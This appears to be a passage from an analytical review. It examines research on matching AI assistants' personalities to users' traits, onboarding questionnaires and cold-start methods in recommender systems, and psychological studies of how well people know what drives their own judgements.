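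The third experiment used participants' scores on all five Big Five traits. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their plan before they collected data. Participants first answered a 44-item questionnaire, which the researchers scored from −2 to 2 on each trait. GPT-4.1 was then instructed to mimic the participant's own scores in one conversation (the mirror) and the same scores with their signs reversed in the other (the inverse). For someone who scored 1 for agreeableness and −0.5 for extraversion, the inverse had scores of −1 and 0.5. On average, participants liked the mirror more, by 0.57 standard deviations. Of the 100 participants, 64 preferred the mirror, and the other 36 preferred the inverse or liked both equally.

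No high trait score distinguished those 36 people. More agreeable and more extraverted people leaned more strongly towards the mirror, and no trait significantly predicted a leaning towards the inverse. This implies that disagreeable introverts leaned least towards their mirrors, but it does not show how many of the 36 a questionnaire could have identified.

The experiment also has a serious ambiguity, because an agreeable person's mirror is agreeable and their inverse is disagreeable. If most participants were agreeable, most would prefer their mirror even if nobody cared about similarity. Let m be a person's agreeableness, and suppose that everyone likes an assistant more by an amount b for each point of agreeableness. The advantage of the mirror over the inverse is then

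b·m − b·(−m) = 2bm

Now suppose instead that people care only about similarity, and like an assistant less by an amount c times the squared distance between its score and theirs. The mirror is at distance 0 and the inverse at distance 2m, so the advantage of the mirror is

0 − (−c·(2m)²) = 4cm²

Both expressions are positive for an agreeable person (m = 1), but for a disagreeable person (m = −1) the first is negative and the second is still positive. Only data from people below the midpoint can therefore distinguish the explanations, and samples usually include few such people. In Rahman and Desai's American sample, for example, agreeableness averaged 4.02 on a scale from 1 to 5.

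Two other results suggest that a common taste for pleasant assistants influenced people's preferences. The mirrors wrote more positive messages than the inverses, by a standard deviation, and fewer negative ones. Castiello and colleagues also calculated how far apart each person's two assistants were. Liking for the mirror rose with this distance (a correlation of 0.28), while liking for the inverse hardly changed. If people cared only about similarity, liking for the mirror should stay level, because it matches everyone perfectly however extreme their profile, and liking for the inverse should fall. Similarity could still explain the pattern if people only notice a resemblance when the traits are strong. A better test would add a third assistant that mirrors another participant. If people liked that assistant as much as their own mirror, resemblance would not explain why they liked their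 own.

The questions favoured similarity too. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers asked them to judge whether they would get along with it if it were a real person. The liking score averaged ratings of six statements, including "I felt that we are similar" and the reverse-scored "I felt that they were different from me". Someone who noticed the resemblance but didn't care about it would still have given a higher score to the AI that mirrored them.

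### A moderate personality for everyone

Rahman and Desai, at Northeastern University, tested whether the strength of an assistant's personality matters more than its match with the user. They asked 150 Americans to plan a day in New York with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Equal thirds used versions that were low, medium or high on all five personality traits, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* includes replies to a question about culture in Manhattan. The low version listed a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art and asked whether either appealed. The high version began "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!"

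Participants rated the medium version higher than the low one on all six measures, including trust, enjoyment and intention to adopt, and higher than the high one on intelligence and likeability.

The headline about similar traits rests on a second analysis. Rahman and Desai treated a person's five scores and the chatbot's five settings (1, 3 or 5 on every trait) as two points in five-dimensional space and measured the distance between them:

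alignment = 1 − distance/√80

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 because the largest possible distance is the square root of 80. Its correlations with the six ratings ranged from 0.23 to 0.30, which looks like good evidence for similarity.

However, people differ much less from one another than the three chatbots did. The average participant scored 4.08 for openness, 3.73 for conscientiousness, 2.63 for extraversion, 4.02 for agreeableness and 3.48 for emotional stability. That person's alignment score would be 0.80 with the medium chatbot, 0.62 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one. A high score therefore mostly shows that someone used the medium chatbot, which people liked best anyway. When the researchers controlled for which chatbot each person used, alignment explained only another 0.9% to 2.5% of the variation in ratings, and this addition was statistically significant only for trust,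 and barely. Even 2.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, which means that if two people used the same chatbot, the better matched one would trust it more about 55% of the time.

Agreeableness may also have broad appeal. In a small preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants read a conversation with a chatbot and said whether they would want it as a teammate. They preferred an agreeable chatbot to a disagreeable one, although the difference was barely statistically significant. They also judged the agreeable one more conscientious and emotionally stable, so changing one trait in the prompt can alter a user's impression of several.

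### Pairings that improve the work

The assistant a person likes most might not be the one they work best with. Ju and Aral (2025) measured both liking and performance in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*. They gave 1,258 Americans a ten-item Big Five survey and paired each with an agent based on GPT-4o, which they randomly instructed to be high or low on each of the five traits. Each pair spent 40 minutes making display advertisements for a think tank's annual report, writing the text and choosing or generating the images together. Participants learned only at the end whether their partner was a human or an AI. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the 7,266 advertisements.

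Several of the 25 pairings of five human traits with five AI traits affected quality. Pairing extraverted people with a conscientious agent was the most harmful, lowering quality by 0.39 standard deviations. Quality also fell when conscientious people worked with an agreeable agent (by 0.29) and when neurotic people worked with a conscientious one (by 0.26). Extraverts wrote better text with an extraverted agent, and conscientious people with a conscientious one, as expected if similar personalities work better together. But open people also wrote better text with a conscientious agent. Ju and Aral conclude that similarity and difference are too coarse to explain which pairings work.

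Participants also rated the teamwork, which was the experiment's closest measure of liking. None of the 25 pairings had a significant effect on these ratings after correction for multiple tests. Agreeable and conscientious people reported better teamwork whichever agent they had. The largest effects of pairing on the social side of teamwork were about 0.20 standard deviations, too small for even this sample to detect reliably. So a pairing could make people's work measurably worse without their ratings clearly showing it. According to a language model's labels of the conversations, the agents in the three worst pairings challenged their partners slightly less and took direction slightly more, which users might not mind.

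The effect of 0.39 is how much more harm a conscientious agent did to someone with the highest possible extraversion score than to someone with the lowest. For two people a quarter of the scale apart, the difference would be about 0.10. A typical user would therefore gain only modestly from being matched, though the gain might be worthwhile for a company that buys millions of advertisements. The researchers also ran some of the advertisements on the social network X, where a rise of one standard deviation in the rated quality of the text was associated with 7% more clicks per view.

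MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) presents the best pairings as findings that businesses can use. Ju and Aral write more cautiously in their paper that the pairings were not fully predictable in advance and may not apply to tasks such as coding. They also founded a company that sells AI personalisation. Random assignment and preregistration make the experiment strong evidence that pairings can matter, but a developer would have to rerun it before using the pairings for a different task or model.

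### Two studies with too few people

In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects. They sorted 32 students into four types with the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, which is similar to the Myers-Briggs test, and had them do four tasks with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. "Rationals" rated GPT-4 more helpful on average (4.3 out of 5, against 3.7 for Claude), while "Idealists" favoured Claude (4.4 against 3.6). Across all the students, the two models' average ratings were almost equal.

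Each of these comparisons involves eight people, four per model. The difference among Rationals was 1.31 standard deviations, but with so few people and one average rating each, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 2.8. If Rationals had no preference at all, two groups of four would still differ by that much about one time in nine, and a difference could have appeared in any of four types. Nobody used both models, so no participant expressed a preference between them. One student who gives everything high marks would shift a group's average considerably. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 also differ in far more than personality, so even if the result held up, it might mean that Rationals care more about getting the data analysis right, which would have no bearing on similarity or complementarity.

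*How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) took a more promising approach by breaking the assistant's personality down into features of the text. Participants adjusted nine features of a response, such as its friendliness, complexity and use of figurative language, until they had the version they liked best. This comes close to measuring how much weight a person gives each feature. Extraverts preferred less friendly, less complex responses, while people high in openness preferred more complex and more figurative ones.

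Chevi and colleagues' study had only ten participants, who made 162 usable choices. That is enough to show which features the group liked, but each participant has a single score for a trait such as extraversion, so any question about traits has just ten data points. The researchers also tested nine features against six characteristics (the Big Five and trust in language models), and two or three of those 54 combinations should look significant by chance alone. They call the study preliminary, and its results are best treated as ideas to test in a larger one.

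### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may come from the number of traits that researchers varied. A single trait is a small part of a personality, and people may not perceive it in a machine. In three experiments, Dregger and colleagues asked people to describe conversational agents and looked for groups of ratings that rose and fell together. They found groups similar to human agreeableness and conscientiousness, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension. When people used Soto and John's questionnaire to describe a machine, the scores were unreliable. An experiment that matches an assistant's extraversion to the user's may therefore be matching something users do not notice. Reversing five traits at once makes a difference that is hard to miss, but it also makes it harder to tell which trait people were reacting to.

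The strength of the personalities also varied widely. Eder and colleagues' prompts pushed the model's questionnaire scores to the ends of the scale. Ju and Aral used a similar method, but when they measured the wording of the agents' messages, the high and low versions of each trait differed by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. With a difference that small, an agent set high on a trait would outscore one set low on these measures only about 54% of the time. Users may dislike an exaggerated personality whatever their own traits, and they may not notice a weak one enough for their traits to affect their preference.

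When each person rates two assistants in one sitting, subtracting one rating from the other removes differences in how generously people rate. The Oxford experiments could therefore detect effects with about 100 people that might be lost among the 150 in the Northeastern study, who each used a single chatbot. But using an assistant that mirrors one's personality and another that is its opposite, one after the other, draws attention to the contrast. Most users don't make that comparison, so a preference that shows up side by side might make little difference to how satisfied they are with the assistant they have.

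The purpose of the conversation probably matters too. The Oxford participants chatted as if with a new acquaintance, the British participants argued about public questions, and the Americans planned a trip or made advertisements. Users may well enjoy an assistant whose personality resembles their own when they want company, but not care about the resemblance when they are planning a trip. If so, Ruth's trait report would help predict whom she would enjoy talking to, but not so much how she wants a spreadsheet formula explained.

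### From a significant interaction to a choice for one user

Most of these studies report interactions, meaning that the effect of the assistant's personality depends on the user's. A statistically significant interaction shows that people with different traits react differently on average, but not that they should get different assistants.

Suppose a developer has two assistants, and people on average like the first more by an amount a, measured in standard deviations of the difference between their two ratings. A trait correlates r with that difference. For a user who is z standard deviations above average on the trait, the predicted difference is

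a + r·z

The developer should switch a user to the second assistant only if that user is predicted to like it more than the first. In the first Oxford experiment, people liked the calm version more by 0.62 standard deviations, and anxiety correlated −0.22 with the difference. Only users more than 2.8 standard deviations above average in anxiety would be predicted to prefer the anxious version, or about one person in 400 if anxiety were normally distributed. Nearly everyone should therefore still get the calm assistant, even though the interaction between anxiety and assistant version was significant.

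In the second experiment, people liked the extraverted version more by only 0.14, and users' extraversion correlated 0.21 with the difference in liking. The prediction now favours the introverted version for the most introverted quarter of users. The next table shows how often the developer would choose the assistant a user prefers, if the trait and the difference in liking are normally distributed and correlate at 0.21.

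| Average advantage of the favourite | Correct if everyone gets the favourite | Correct if the trait decides | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | about 7 points |
| 0.14 | 56% | 58% | about 2.5 points |
| 0.62 | 73% | 73% | almost none |

A trait with the same correlation improves predictions of users' preferences by seven percentage points when neither assistant is a general favourite, but doesn't improve them when one clearly is. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a correlation estimated from about 100 people will be as strong among new users.

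The 64% who preferred an assistant that mirrored their personality were choosing between that and one with the opposite personality, which no company would offer Ruth. The realistic alternative is one friendly, moderately outgoing assistant for all users. To find out what Ruth's questionnaire adds, researchers would have to let people compare their mirrors with that assistant.

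## What onboarding questionnaires achieve in recommender systems

Most film and music services predict what a person will like by comparing their ratings with other people's, a method called collaborative filtering. New users have no ratings to compare, which is known as the cold start problem, so services usually show them whatever is popular. A sign-up questionnaire is useful only if it leads to better recommendations than popularity alone would, in the period before the user's own behaviour makes it redundant.

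### Four things to ask a new user

A service can ask for demographic details such as age and gender, favourite genres, answers to a personality quiz, or ratings of particular films. Age, genre and personality help only if the system has learned from other people how they relate to films, whereas a rating is already a reaction to a film. In *Getting to Know You* (2002), Rashid, Albert and colleagues describe the premise of collaborative filtering as the idea that the best predictor of what a person likes is what else she likes.

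Rashid and colleagues worked on MovieLens, a film recommender run by the GroupLens laboratory at the University of Minnesota. For years, MovieLens required users to rate 15 films before it gave them personalized recommendations. Netflix only invites new members to pick a few titles they like, and it starts those who skip this step with a varied set of popular titles. What members watch then supersedes their initial picks. Netflix does not use age or gender to make recommendations.

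Demographics may be the weakest of the four. *Alleviating the New User Problem in Collaborative Filtering by Exploiting Personality Information* (Fernández-Tobías, Braunhofer and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work by some of the same researchers in which personality improved recommendations more than demographics did, and even a single trait made a considerable difference.

### From answers to predictions

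Imagine a table with a row for every user and a column for every film, mostly blank because nobody has seen most films. Matrix factorisation fills the blanks. It gives each film a short list of numbers, the vector q, and each user a vector p of the same length. It then adjusts all the vectors until they reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. The predicted rating, relative to the film's average, is

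q·p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

The dimensions have no names, but suppose there are two, and that comedies happen to score high on the first and horror films on the second.

When Ruth joins, the system already has the film vectors and needs only her p. It chooses the p that minimises

Σ(rᵢ − qᵢ·p)² + λ‖p‖²

where rᵢ is her rating of film i relative to the average. The sum measures how badly p fits her ratings, and the λ term penalises extreme tastes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

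p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀr

where Q has one row for each film she rated and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose Ruth rates a comedy with vector (1, 0) one point above average and a horror film with vector (0, 1) one point below. QᵀQ is then the identity matrix. With λ = 1, QᵀQ + λI is twice the identity, so multiplying by its inverse halves Qᵀr. Since Qᵀr is (1, −1), p = (0.5, −0.5). For a comedy with a few frights, with vector (0.8, 0.2), her predicted rating is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30 points above the film's average.

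Without λ the prediction would be 0.60. The system halves it because one rating is noisy evidence of taste. If tastes and rating errors are both normally distributed, the best λ is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of tastes, so a λ of 1 means the two variances are equal. If the error variance were four times as large, λ would be 4, p would shrink to (0.2, −0.2) and the prediction would fall to 0.12. That much noise is plausible, at least for assistants, given how often people changed their choice when they judged the same pair of AI answers again.

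If Ruth rates nothing, p is zero and every prediction equals the film's average, so the system is back to a pooled model. A questionnaire replaces the zero with a better guess. Perhaps people who tick "comedy" turn out to have an average p of (0.4, 0), in which case the system can start Ruth there. If she then rates n films with the vector (1, 0), the weight that remains on the starting guess for that dimension is

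λ / (λ + n)

With λ = 1, her tick counts for half after one rating and a tenth after nine.

Real systems often give too much weight to a handful of ratings. In GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*, researchers hid most of some MovieLens users' ratings and tested three popular algorithms on the rest. On most measures, the best algorithm needed two or three ratings to beat a film's plain average, and at least four to beat an average adjusted for how generously the user rates. An algorithm that compares films needed 13 ratings to predict more accurately than the plain average, and was still worse than the adjusted average at 19. Matrix factorisation did well, but made the least personal recommendations. Using a little personal information about a new user can therefore give worse results than using none, and an algorithm avoids this partly by staying close to the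 average.

### Choosing what to ask

A question is worth asking if the user can answer it and if people's answers differ. Rashid and colleagues measured the second quality by entropy, the average number of bits of information in an answer:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is here the share of people who give each possible rating. If everybody likes *Titanic*, learning that Ruth likes it conveys nothing. But a film that divides opinion is no use if she hasn't seen it, so they also tried multiplying entropy by popularity. Suppose 60% of users have seen a film and 90% of those liked it. An answer carries 0.47 bits, and showing the film to a new user yields 0.28 bits on average. A film that splits its audience evenly carries a full bit, but if only 5% have seen it the expected yield is 0.05.

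They first simulated sign-up with the records of 7,335 active users. Choosing by entropy alone did worst, because it favoured obscure films. In a pilot with real users, two people looked through several hundred titles before they found ten they could rate. Another strategy, which looked for films similar to those the user had already rated, found the most films that people had seen, but its predictions from 57 ratings were only about as accurate as predictions from eight ratings of random films. The researchers suspect that it showed *Star Trek* fans one *Star Trek* film after another. In the formula, ratings of ten films with nearly the same vector measure one part of p ten times and leave the rest at zero.

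The researchers then tried the more promising strategies on 351 people who joined MovieLens over ten days. Each page listed ten films, and sign-up ended once a user had rated ten or more.

| How the site chose films | Average pages needed | Users who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 1.9 | 11% |
| Similarity to films already rated | 2.3 | 11% |
| Popularity combined with entropy | 4.0 | 14% |
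| Mostly at random | 7.0 | 21% |

The people in the last row had declined to take part in the experiment and may simply have been less patient. The gap between 11% and 14% comes from three people, but the difference in effort is clearer. In the simulation, the simplest approach, using popular films, had also given predictions nearly as accurate as the best strategy's.

In an adaptive questionnaire, each question depends on the previous answers. In the version by Nadav Golbandi and colleagues, which Fernández-Tobías and colleagues summarise, each node in a decision tree is a film. The next film people are asked about depends on whether they loved the current one, hated it or don't know it. This reduced prediction errors more than the same researchers' fixed lists did.

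Other designers get more information from each answer by asking about several films at once. In *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, Loepp, Hussein and Ziegler (2014) have the user choose repeatedly between two sets of films. MovieLens used to ask new users for 15 ratings, which usually took over five minutes. It now has them choose among groups of films, each illustrated by three titles and three descriptive tags, and treats each user as a typical fan of the groups she picks. According to GroupLens' *Onboarding new users in recommender systems*, this took less than half as long, and users found their first recommendations more useful. Predicted ratings became slightly less accurate, because picking a group doesn't reveal whether someone is a harsh or a generous rater. That matters little to someone who only wants a good list, since generosity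 raises all her ratings equally and doesn't change their order.

A sign-up process that takes more effort can sometimes keep more users. In 2003, Sean McNee and three colleagues from the MovieLens team compared a sign-up in which the system chose the films with one in which users named films themselves. Both produced accurate predictions. Naming films took longer, but users who did it were more loyal to the site afterwards. A mixture of the two methods was less accurate and did not increase loyalty. The number of people who abandon a sign-up form therefore reflects only part of its effect on whether users stay.

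### What a personality quiz adds

Personality quizzes appeal to designers because a person's traits are the same whether she is choosing films or music. Early systems used them to find similar users. Rong Hu and Pearl Pu, for example, correlated two people's five trait scores and recommended music that similar people liked. Adding this to a system based on ratings improved it significantly. In *Personality Based User Similarity Measure for a Collaborative Recommender System*, Tkalčič, Kunaver and Tasic (2009) found that personality worked as well as or better than ratings for measuring similarity, depending on the measure. These tests were small, with 111 users in Hu and Pu's and 52 in a study by Tkalčič and colleagues. One later film recommender did no better when it matched people on the Big Five than when it matched them on ratings.

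Fernández-Tobías and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 159,551 Facebook users who had taken a Big Five questionnaire and had "liked" books, films or music. They extended matrix factorisation by giving each personality attribute a vector of its own, y, and adding it to the user's:

prediction = q·(p + Σy)

For a new user, p contributes nothing, so the predictions come entirely from personality. The researchers took people with at least 20 likes, hid all the likes from the system, and then revealed them one at a time.

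For users who had revealed no likes in the domain being recommended, the methods tested improved the precision of recommendations by between 6% and 94%. The quiz doesn't account for that whole range, because one method also used a person's likes in another domain, such as her favourite musicians when recommending films. That method roughly doubled precision for films. The percentages are also relative, so a 94% improvement could mean that two good suggestions in a hundred became about four.

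For people who had not entered any likes, the items that the personality model recommended were on average only 10% to 20% less popular than those on a list of the most popular items, which suggests that the quiz did little to personalize the recommendations. Once people had entered a few likes, adding personality brought no significant improvement over the same model without it.

The formula for how much weight a starting guess keeps predicts this pattern, and some designers build the pattern into their systems. *Big-Five, MPTI, Eysenck or HEXACO* (2021) describes systems that use only personality at first, then add similarity of ratings once the user starts to rate. Asking people to name a few favourites takes less time than a 20-question quiz and soon makes the quiz unnecessary. The quiz makes most sense where people have nothing yet to rate.

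### Stated genres and actual listening

A question about favourite genres is closer to the eventual choice than a question about personality. Researchers in Europe had 267 people rate 14 music genres, then recorded what they played from a shared collection at work. The correlation between a person's rating of a genre and the share of listening time they gave it ranged from 0.11 for alternative to 0.43 for dance, with an average of about 0.27. At that average, the person who rates a genre higher than another person does will also play it more about 59% of the time. This figure is approximate because many people never played some of the genres.

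Part of the error came from the genre labels. People who said they liked alternative music played hardly any more of the music labelled alternative, but they did play more of the music labelled rock (0.38). Ratings of heavy metal also predicted listening to rock (0.44) better than listening to heavy metal (0.28). The listeners had described a real taste, but the people who labelled the files used the genre names differently. Ruth's "concise" may likewise describe a real preference but be interpreted differently from how she meant it.

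Availability mattered too. Across genres, the group's average listening time correlated 0.99 with how much of each genre the collection held, and nearly half the collection was rock. File counts alone could have predicted the average listener's habits, although the collection partly reflected users' tastes because they had uploaded the music themselves. The questionnaire helped predict which users would differ from the average.

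The researchers also had Big Five scores for 138 of these people, and the scores were more closely related to the genres people said they liked than to the genres they played. Extraverts gave higher ratings to pop, dance and rap (correlations of about 0.2), but extraversion had almost no relation to how much people listened to each genre (0.03, −0.07 and 0.05). Of the 70 pairs of a trait and a genre, only openness with jazz and neuroticism with classical music showed a significant link for both stated liking and listening. A study that compares a personality quiz with a list of favourite genres may therefore overstate how well the quiz would predict listening.

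People may play different music at home than at work. Deezer's *Music streaming* (2025) announced a four-year research programme that will examine, among other things, where users' stated preferences match their listening habits over the long term.

When stated and inferred tastes disagree, the inference may be wrong. *How to measure musical preference on Facebook?* (2020) compared people's survey answers with the interests Facebook had assigned them for advertisers. Facebook had linked 81% of them to rock and a quarter to classical music, the least common genre. It overcounted rock, electronic music and hip-hop relative to the survey, and undercounted world music.

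### From stars to thumbs

Ratings depend on what people think the scale is for. In 2017 Netflix replaced its five stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that many members thought of themselves as reviewers, because star ratings on shopping sites contribute to a public average, but Netflix was using their stars to choose what to show them next. When people saw thumbs, they understood that they were teaching the system their tastes.

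*Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that the company tested the change in 2016 with hundreds of thousands of members and received 200% more ratings, or three times as many. A thumbs rating carries at most one bit of information and a five-star rating at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so three thumbs ratings can convey slightly more than one star rating. Real ratings carry less because people use the scale unevenly. On MovieLens, for example, the average was close to 4 out of 5. Averaging over more ratings also reduces error. But the published result is about how often people rated, and more ratings don't by themselves make the recommendations better.

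Thumbs may also be a better measure than stars of what members want to watch. Netflix noticed that some members gave five stars to documentaries and three to silly films, but watched the silly films more often. A star rating given as a review judges quality, while a thumbs-up means that the member wants more of the same. That is closer to the behaviour Netflix wants to predict, in line with Ajzen and Fishbein's compatibility principle.

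Even so, Netflix trusted viewing more than either. "People aren't always accurate or honest about their own tastes," Todd Yellin of Netflix says in HuffPost's *How to get the most out of Netflix*. He explains that finishing a film influences the algorithm more than watching 15 minutes of it. HuffPost therefore advises readers to leave a favourite film running in the background, which would affect their recommendations more than a five-star rating. Viewing records therefore contain errors too, aside from whether people are glad they spent the time watching.

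### Language models and new users

A language model can supply a starting guess about a new user's preferences without a database of past ratings. In Arcanjo, Li and Stein's *Agentic-Priors* (2026), the model estimates the user's trade-offs in ordinary terms, such as how much money she would give up to save an hour. The system converts these estimates into a starting guess about how much each factor matters in her choices, and updates that guess as she chooses. On seven sets of choice data, predictions made before the user had chosen anything were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate with this method than with no starting information.

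That baseline is weaker than a pooled model, which reflects what people typically want. Arcanjo and colleagues also compared their method with models fitted to surveys of other people, and found that it performed about as well as a model fitted to 6 to 40 respondents. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from general knowledge about people, which a company with thousands of users already has.

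*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a method for asking users what style of answer they want from an assistant. The method learns from complete preference profiles which preferences go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples too. It then picks the most informative question for each new user and infers the preferences it never asked about, much as matrix factorisation infers a liking for one film from ratings of others. On medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions, it reached 80.8% agreement with users' preferences. A system trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions reached 68.5% and needed between 2.5 and 15 times as many interactions. Even simple linear regression beat the trained system by a wide margin.

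The result suggests that a short questionnaire can replace a long one. But the researchers measured agreement with preferences they assumed were correct. If Ruth's full profile would have included "concise", a short questionnaire would identify that preference sooner, but it would not show whether she picks the shorter answer.

### From films to an assistant's answers

Most of this arithmetic also works for assistants. If q holds measured properties of a response, such as its length and warmth, then p holds the weight Ruth gives each property. Her tick for "concise" provides a starting guess for one of these weights, which the system then corrects using her choices.

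An assistant has no equivalent of the film vectors. A recommender learns a film's vector from many people's ratings, so the vector can capture qualities that nobody has named. An assistant writes a new response each time, so nobody has rated it before. In 2009, Pilászy and Tikk studied the same problem with newly released films and found that even ten ratings of a film predicted other people's ratings better than its metadata did. A language model can extract far more from a text than the films' metadata contained, but it still has no reactions to that text from other users.

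Rating examples also takes users longer with an assistant than with a film service. Ruth can rate a film she saw ten years ago in a second or two, which is how newcomers to MovieLens could rate ten films in about two pages. To rate sample answers, she would have to read them first, and they would answer questions she might never ask. Giving a general self-description is quicker, which may be one reason assistants rely on it. A film service can also show her ten titles and needs only one to appeal to her, whereas an assistant usually gives one answer.

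The largest difference from a film service is that an assistant's best answer depends on the request. If Ruth enjoys a comedy, that is evidence that she will enjoy similar comedies whenever she watches them. But the length of answer she wants may depend on the subject, like one of Mischel's behavioural signatures. The system might therefore need a separate p for each kind of request, with fewer of her choices to estimate each one. After 30 choices about one kind of request, with λ = 1, her starting guess would have about 3% of the weight. If the same 30 choices were spread evenly over ten kinds of request, it would have 25% of the weight in each. A self-description could therefore stay useful for longer in an assistant than in a film service, but only if it is true of each kind of request.

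## How well people know what drives their own judgements

If an assistant uses Ruth's tick for "concise" to make a starting guess about how much length matters to her, it assumes that she knows. Psychologists have tested this kind of self-knowledge since the 1960s in stockbrokers, doctors, job applicants and speed daters. People often know a good deal about what drives their judgements, but how much they seem to know depends on how researchers compare their reports with their judgements.

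### Policy capturing

Policy capturing works out the weights a person uses from the judgements she makes. A researcher shows her many cases with varied features, records her rating of each one and fits a regression:

Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + e

Y is her rating, each X is a feature of the case, each b is the weight of that feature, and e is the part of her rating that the features don't explain. The researcher then asks her how much each feature mattered and compares her answers with the fitted weights.

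Suppose Ruth says that size and light matter equally to her in a flat, and then rates four flats out of 100.

| Flat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Large and bright | 82 |
| Large and dark | 78 |
| Small and bright | 42 |
| Small and dark | 38 |

Her ratings average 80 for the large flats and 40 for the small ones, so size has a weight of 40. They average 62 for the bright flats and 58 for the dark ones, so light has a weight of 4. She reported giving size and light equal weight, but her ratings depend on size ten times as much as on light.

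She could still be right about herself. If "large" means 120 square metres and "small" means 30, while the bright flats have only one more window than the dark ones, these four flats gave her little chance to show that she cares about light. A fitted weight depends on how much the feature varied among the cases. Regression can't separate two features that always occur together, and a simple weighted sum misses features that matter only in combination. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks on 11 factors, and found that both relied substantially on such combinations.

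### The lens model

People often judge qualities that nobody can observe directly. In the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, they infer these qualities from visible cues. *Error parsing* explains Brunswik's view that such cues are never perfect indicators. An interviewer infers ability from a candidate's fluency, and a reader may infer from an answer's length that it is informative. If Ruth says she values informative answers and a researcher finds that she rewards long ones, she may have described the quality she inferred, while the researcher measured the cue she inferred it from.

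When researchers know the true value of the quality, they can fit a second regression that predicts it from the same cues. The correlation between a person's judgements and the truth is then roughly

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth, Rₛ measures how well they predict the person's judgements, and G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. The full equation adds a term, usually small, for anything that both regressions miss.

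*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgement tasks studied over five decades (249 in the version published in 2008). Average accuracy was 0.55, with G at 0.81, Rₑ at 0.79 and Rₛ at 0.80. The meta-analysis measures how well people judge, not how well they can describe their judging, although researchers sometimes cite it as evidence about self-insight.

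Even a person with perfect self-insight would be hard to predict, because an Rₛ of 0.80 means that the fitted weights explain only 64% of the variation in their judgements. The rest comes from inconsistency or from information that the regression leaves out. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that replacing people with regression models of their own judgements would raise accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64, because a model applies the same weights every time.

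### Reported weights and fitted weights

In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies that compared the weights people reported with the weights fitted to their judgements, and found serious discrepancies. People tended to overstate how much they relied on minor cues and understate how much they relied on a few major ones, much as Ruth did with the flats.

In *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, John and Edwards (1978) reviewed the evidence and argued that this conclusion was no longer justifiable, if it ever had been. Part of the discrepancy came from the choice of statistic. Some researchers had defined a feature's weight as the share of variation it explains. For uncorrelated features with equal spread, that share is proportional to the square of the feature's coefficient. Suppose three such features have coefficients in the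 ratio 6:3:1, and a person correctly reports weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The squares are in the ratio 36:9:1, so the features' shares of the explained variation are 78%, 20% and 2%, and the person's accurate report looks far too even. When Brehmer and Qvarnström told people in 1976 how much weight to give two cues, people took the numbers to mean coefficients, not shares of variation.

Significance tests can cause a similar error. Some researchers counted a cue as used only if its coefficient was statistically significant. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* argues that this ignores the risk of missing a real effect. If there are too few cases, a person who truthfully reports using six cues may appear to use only three.

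Reported weights sometimes predict people's choices better than fitted ones. John and Edwards describe a 1971 field study of 30 job applicants by Huber, Daneshgar and Ford. When the researchers ranked jobs using the weights applicants reported, the job an applicant eventually took came first for 18 of the 30, compared with only nine when they used weights fitted to the applicants' ratings of job descriptions. Applicants could take only jobs they were offered, so the outcome reflects more than their preferences, but that should have hurt both sets of predictions.

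People may also know more about their weights than they can put into numbers. In Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), many people could pick out the weights fitted to their own judgements from those fitted to other people's. But recognition is also an imperfect test. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors were no better at identifying the prescribing policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. A doctor may therefore fail to recognise a fitted policy just because policies are hard to recognise.

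### Explaining a choice after making it

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against self-insight in 1977. They argued that people have little access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people explain a judgement, they usually apply a theory about what would plausibly cause it, so the explanation is accurate only when the theory happens to be correct.

In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another experiment, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked students to assess a job applicant and varied details such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee. The students'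 accounts of what had influenced them closely resembled the guesses of people who had only been told about the situation. For most of the judgements, the accounts had little relation to the measured effects of those details.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that these experiments compared individuals' explanations with average effects across a group. About 40% of shoppers chose the stockings on the far right, but about 25% would have done so even if position had no effect. Position therefore explains only roughly 15 of the 40 percentage points, and most of the people who chose that pair and denied that position influenced them could have been right. Their denials are also a poor measure of how well people understand the influence of features they deliberately compare, because people don't regard position on a table as a quality of stockings.

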